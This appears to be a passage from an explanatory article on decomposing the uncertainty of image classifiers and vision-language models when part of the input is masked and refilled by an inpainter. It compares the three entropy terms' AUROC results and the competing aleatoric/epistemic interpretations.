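| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0 |

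In the second row, the head doesn't affect either model's prediction, so all the disagreement is between the models. The last row shows a weakness of the formula. The models disagree on every completion, but the model term is zero because each model's average is 0.55. Based on the hidden-content term, uncovering the head looks useful, although the models' joint prediction would still be 0.55 afterwards. The paper's appendix gives an alternative that averages the models for each completion before comparing the completions, which makes the hidden-content term in the last row zero.

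### Questions about partly hidden photographs

Vision-language models seldom indicate on their own that an image lacks the evidence for an answer. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of physics videos, in which a single change makes the outcome of one video impossible to determine. The best model scored only 0.292 on a metric that requires correct answers when the outcome can be determined and abstention when it can't. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) likewise found that eight models were not cautious enough about spatial questions when visual evidence was missing. A score calculated outside the model could therefore be useful.

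Vashurin and colleagues tested their method with four vision-language models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4, Phi-4-multimodal and MiniCPM-o 4.5. One test used 500 photographs from VQS, a collection that pairs photographs with questions and human answers. They made two versions of each photograph, with a randomly placed grey square covering 10% of one and 30% of the other. FLUX.1 Fill then produced five completions of each version, using the same general instruction every time and without being given the question.

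The other test used ImageNet photographs, and the question was always what the picture shows. Here the mask percentages refer to the rectangle around the object, so a 30% mask hides much less of the photograph than it does in VQS. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, described what might be under the mask, and a newer inpainter, FLUX.2 klein, painted each description.

Free-form answers have no fixed list of classes, so the entropy took several steps:

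1. Each model gave ten answers to the question for each completion, which made 200 answers per masked photograph.
2. Each model computed the probability of every distinct answer in this pool for every completion, including answers that only other models had given.
3. A separate language model put two answers in the same group if each implied the other.
4. The groups then served as classes in the entropy formulas.

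The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. For mask size, the positive cases are the photographs with the 30% mask. For wrong answers, they are the masked photographs that the models together answered incorrectly:

| Score | Mask size, VQS | Mask size, ImageNet | Wrong answers, VQS (10% / 30% mask) | Wrong answers, ImageNet (10% / 30% mask) |
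|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-content term | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.72 |
| Remaining term | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Model term | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
| Total on the grey-masked photograph, without refilling | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.77 |

Only the hidden-content term responds clearly to mask size. On ImageNet, its share of the total grew steadily as the mask increased from 10% to 50% of the rectangle, while the shares of the other two terms fell. When the models received the grey-masked photographs instead, their uncertainty also grew with the mask, but the split between the two usual parts hardly changed, so it did not indicate that missing content was the cause. The hidden-content term also works with a single model, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.65 on both collections.

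The remaining term detects wrong answers better than the hidden-content term in all four cases. But the total entropy on the grey-masked photograph does about as well as either, needs no inpainter, and uses a fifth as many images. Refilling therefore helps identify a reason for the uncertainty, but adds little if the only aim is to predict errors.

### What the test of mask size measures

An AUROC of 0.66 or 0.69 is modest, which may be partly because the test uses mask size to stand in for missing evidence. A large square can leave the relevant part of a photograph visible, while a small one can hide it. Suppose 30% masks hide the necessary evidence in 40% of photographs and 10% masks do so in 15%. A detector that recognised missing evidence perfectly, giving 1 when it was missing and 0 otherwise, would still have an AUROC of only about 0.63 for telling the two mask sizes apart.

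The test may also overstate how well the hidden-content term works. With a larger mask, the inpainter produces more of the picture, so the completions differ more from one another, and more of each one can contain the faults described in the section on grey patches. The term could rise for these reasons even if the mask hid nothing important. Comparing masks of equal size over relevant and irrelevant regions would separate the effect of mask size from the effect of hiding relevant content. VQS includes outlines of the regions that the questions refer to, but Vashurin and colleagues didn't use them to place the masks.

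One of their text experiments comes closer to such a comparison. They took 1,000 passages, each with a question, and removed the sentences containing the evidence for the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote five possible additions to each passage. The hidden-content term distinguished damaged from intact passages with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for the remaining term and 0.52 for the model term. However, GPT-5.6 Luna was given the question and could mark a passage as already answerable, which left it unchanged, so the result depends partly on GPT-5.6 Luna's assessment of what was missing.

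In the same experiment, the models answered 92.0% of the questions correctly with the full passages and 36.4% with the damaged ones. Averaging over the five generated additions raised accuracy on the damaged passages only to 47.2%. Plausible completions can show that missing information matters, but they rarely supply it, so the suggested action is to obtain the real content. In *AQuA* (2026), two small vision-language models trained to handle ambiguity answered 80% and 73% of 100 highly ambiguous questions about images after one clarifying hint.

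### Classification with the object hidden

When the list of classes is fixed, the classifier gives the probabilities directly. Vashurin and colleagues trained twenty ResNet-50 networks on different random samples of ImageNet and applied them to 499 photographs. The masks were rectangles covering 10%, 50% or 100% of the box around the object.

GPT-5.6 Luna was given each masked photograph and the position of the mask, but not the name of the object. It proposed up to five kinds of content for the masked area and gave each a probability. The researchers then drew five at random with replacement, so a likely kind could appear several times. GPT-5.6 Luna turned each draw into a caption for FLUX.2 klein. Afterwards, the researchers checked that every visible pixel was unchanged.

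They also tested whether the terms could identify unfamiliar images. For this they used 499 pictures from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These are the AUROC values:

| Score | Mask size, 10% vs 50% | Mask size, 10% vs 100% | Wrong class (10% / 50% / 100% mask) | Unfamiliar images (10% / 50% / 100% mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-content term | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.58 |
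| Remaining term | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.46 |
| Model term | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.64 |

The hidden-content term does better here than with the vision-language models, but the contrast between the masks is also greater. When the whole box is hidden, the remaining term responds almost as strongly to mask size, though in theory it should measure only the uncertainty left once the content is known. This is probably because some completions contain only water or grass and no ImageNet object, so the networks have nothing definite to classify. Vashurin and colleagues point out that heavily masked images are themselves unfamiliar to such networks.

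The model term identifies unfamiliar images better than the remaining term only when the mask covers the whole box. That comparison is uneven because the ordinary photographs lose the entire object, whereas each rendition loses a randomly placed square of about the same average area, which may leave much of the object visible. This probably helps to explain why the remaining term falls to 0.46, which means it was higher for the ordinary photographs slightly more often than for the renditions.

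Both image experiments count errors on the grey-masked pictures but compute the three terms from the completions. The grey patch itself may cause some of the errors, and completions can't reveal those.

A test with sound gave the clearest separation. Twenty classifiers had to name the composer of each of 100 ten-second piano recordings in which silence replaced one, three or five seconds. After a generator filled the gaps, the hidden-content term distinguished one-second from three-second gaps with an AUROC of 0.97.

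### Which part is the model's fault

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the usual distinction between two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity and remains however well a model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more training could reduce. When several models classify the same input, researchers usually treat disagreement between the models as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of their predictions as aleatoric uncertainty.

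In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) vary the input to a single model, because training several large language models is expensive. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", another language model generates clarifications that each name a country. They treat the spread of answers across clarifications as aleatoric uncertainty, because the question is ambiguous no matter how well the model has learned. They treat the average entropy that remains after clarification as epistemic uncertainty.

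Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use the same interpretation but a different entropy, which counts answers with similar meanings as partly the same. One of their examples is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball. If the model always names the same team when the question is about teams, and the same player when it is about players, all of its uncertainty is aleatoric rather than epistemic.

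With one model, their formulas and those of Vashurin and colleagues split the entropy in the same way. The dispute is about what to call the remaining term. Vashurin and colleagues object that it can be large even for a perfect model. For example, a model might have to predict how a coin will land from a photograph, with one corner masked, of the coin in mid-air. A perfect model gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each for every completion, so the remaining term is one bit. Calling this term epistemic would suggest that more training could reduce it, although the model is already perfect.

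The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a weak classifier gives "goose" a probability of 0.55 on every completion of a sharp photograph that any birdwatcher could identify. The remaining term is 0.99 bits, and Vashurin and colleagues' label for it implies that the classifier should abstain, although a better classifier would solve the problem. They reply that a single model's predictions can't show how much the model has failed to learn, so a model term of zero doesn't mean that it has learned everything it needs. Using several models can help only if they disagree, and twenty networks with the same design and overlapping training data may all give 0.55.

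The size of the remaining term therefore doesn't show whether it comes from the input or from the networks. That depends on whether the complete input determines the answer. Vashurin and colleagues accept that when it does, attributing the term to the networks is justified. Most complete photographs of geese do determine the answer, so in their ImageNet experiments much of the remaining term is probably weakness that the networks share, despite the name "residual aleatoric". Hou and colleagues state that their interpretation assumes ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that this departs from the traditional definition.

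The experiments also don't show whether the remaining term measures missing knowledge. Walha and colleagues didn't test this. They tested how well the spread across clarifications detects ambiguous questions and how well the total predicts errors. Vashurin and colleagues found that the remaining term predicts errors, but that fits both views, since a model makes mistakes when it lacks knowledge and also when the outcome is random.

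Other authors question the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which adding a second feature separates two overlapping classes. This lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because there is now more empty space between the training examples. Uncovering part of an image could have the same effect.

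*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not random and cannot be reduced by any amount of additional data of the usual kind, but disappears after a single observation of another kind. Uncertainty about a goose's hidden head is similar, since a million more training photographs won't show this particular head, but removing the mask will. *Position* (2025) also treats missing input information as a separate category, called underspecification. The hidden-content term fits this view and lets us avoid classifying the missing head as either chance or ignorance.

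### Five completions and a generator's guesses

Five completions give a noisy estimate for a single photograph. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15, on average one in sixteen sets of five contains only one kind of head, which makes the hidden-content term zero instead of 0.54 bits. The estimate is also too low on average, at about 0.44 bits. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) describes the general cause, which is that entropy calculated from a small sample tends to underestimate the true entropy. Five equally weighted completions also cannot give a hidden-content term above log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, though the true value could be higher with 1,000 classes and the whole object hidden.

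The low average matters less for AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Random error affects that order, so more completions would probably improve the results somewhat. For a decision about one photograph, both the low average and the random error matter, and five unanimous completions are still consistent with a flip rate of up to 45%.

More completions wouldn't correct a generator that paints the wrong things. Photographs with masks and correct labels show how often each class occurs with a given visible part, but not why. Suppose 55% of the birds with a certain visible body are geese and 45% are swans. If seeing the head would always identify the bird, all 0.99 bits of uncertainty belong to the hidden-content term. If the birds are too blurred to identify even with their heads, all 0.99 bits belong to the remaining term. The labels are the same in both cases, so the split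 must come from assumptions about what is under the mask. Vashurin and colleagues state this limit and add that the hidden-content term was the best indicator of missing information with every generator they used. But each generator worked on different material, so the experiments don't show how much the value for one photograph would change with another inpainter.

Hou and colleagues did change the generator while keeping the questions the same. They tried to detect ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a collection in which people had marked the ambiguities and written out the possible meanings. The AUROC was 0.67 with clarifications from a small language model trained for the purpose, 0.72 with clarifications from GPT-4, and 0.90 with the meanings that people had written. The same annotations determined which questions counted as ambiguous, which may explain part of the last gain.
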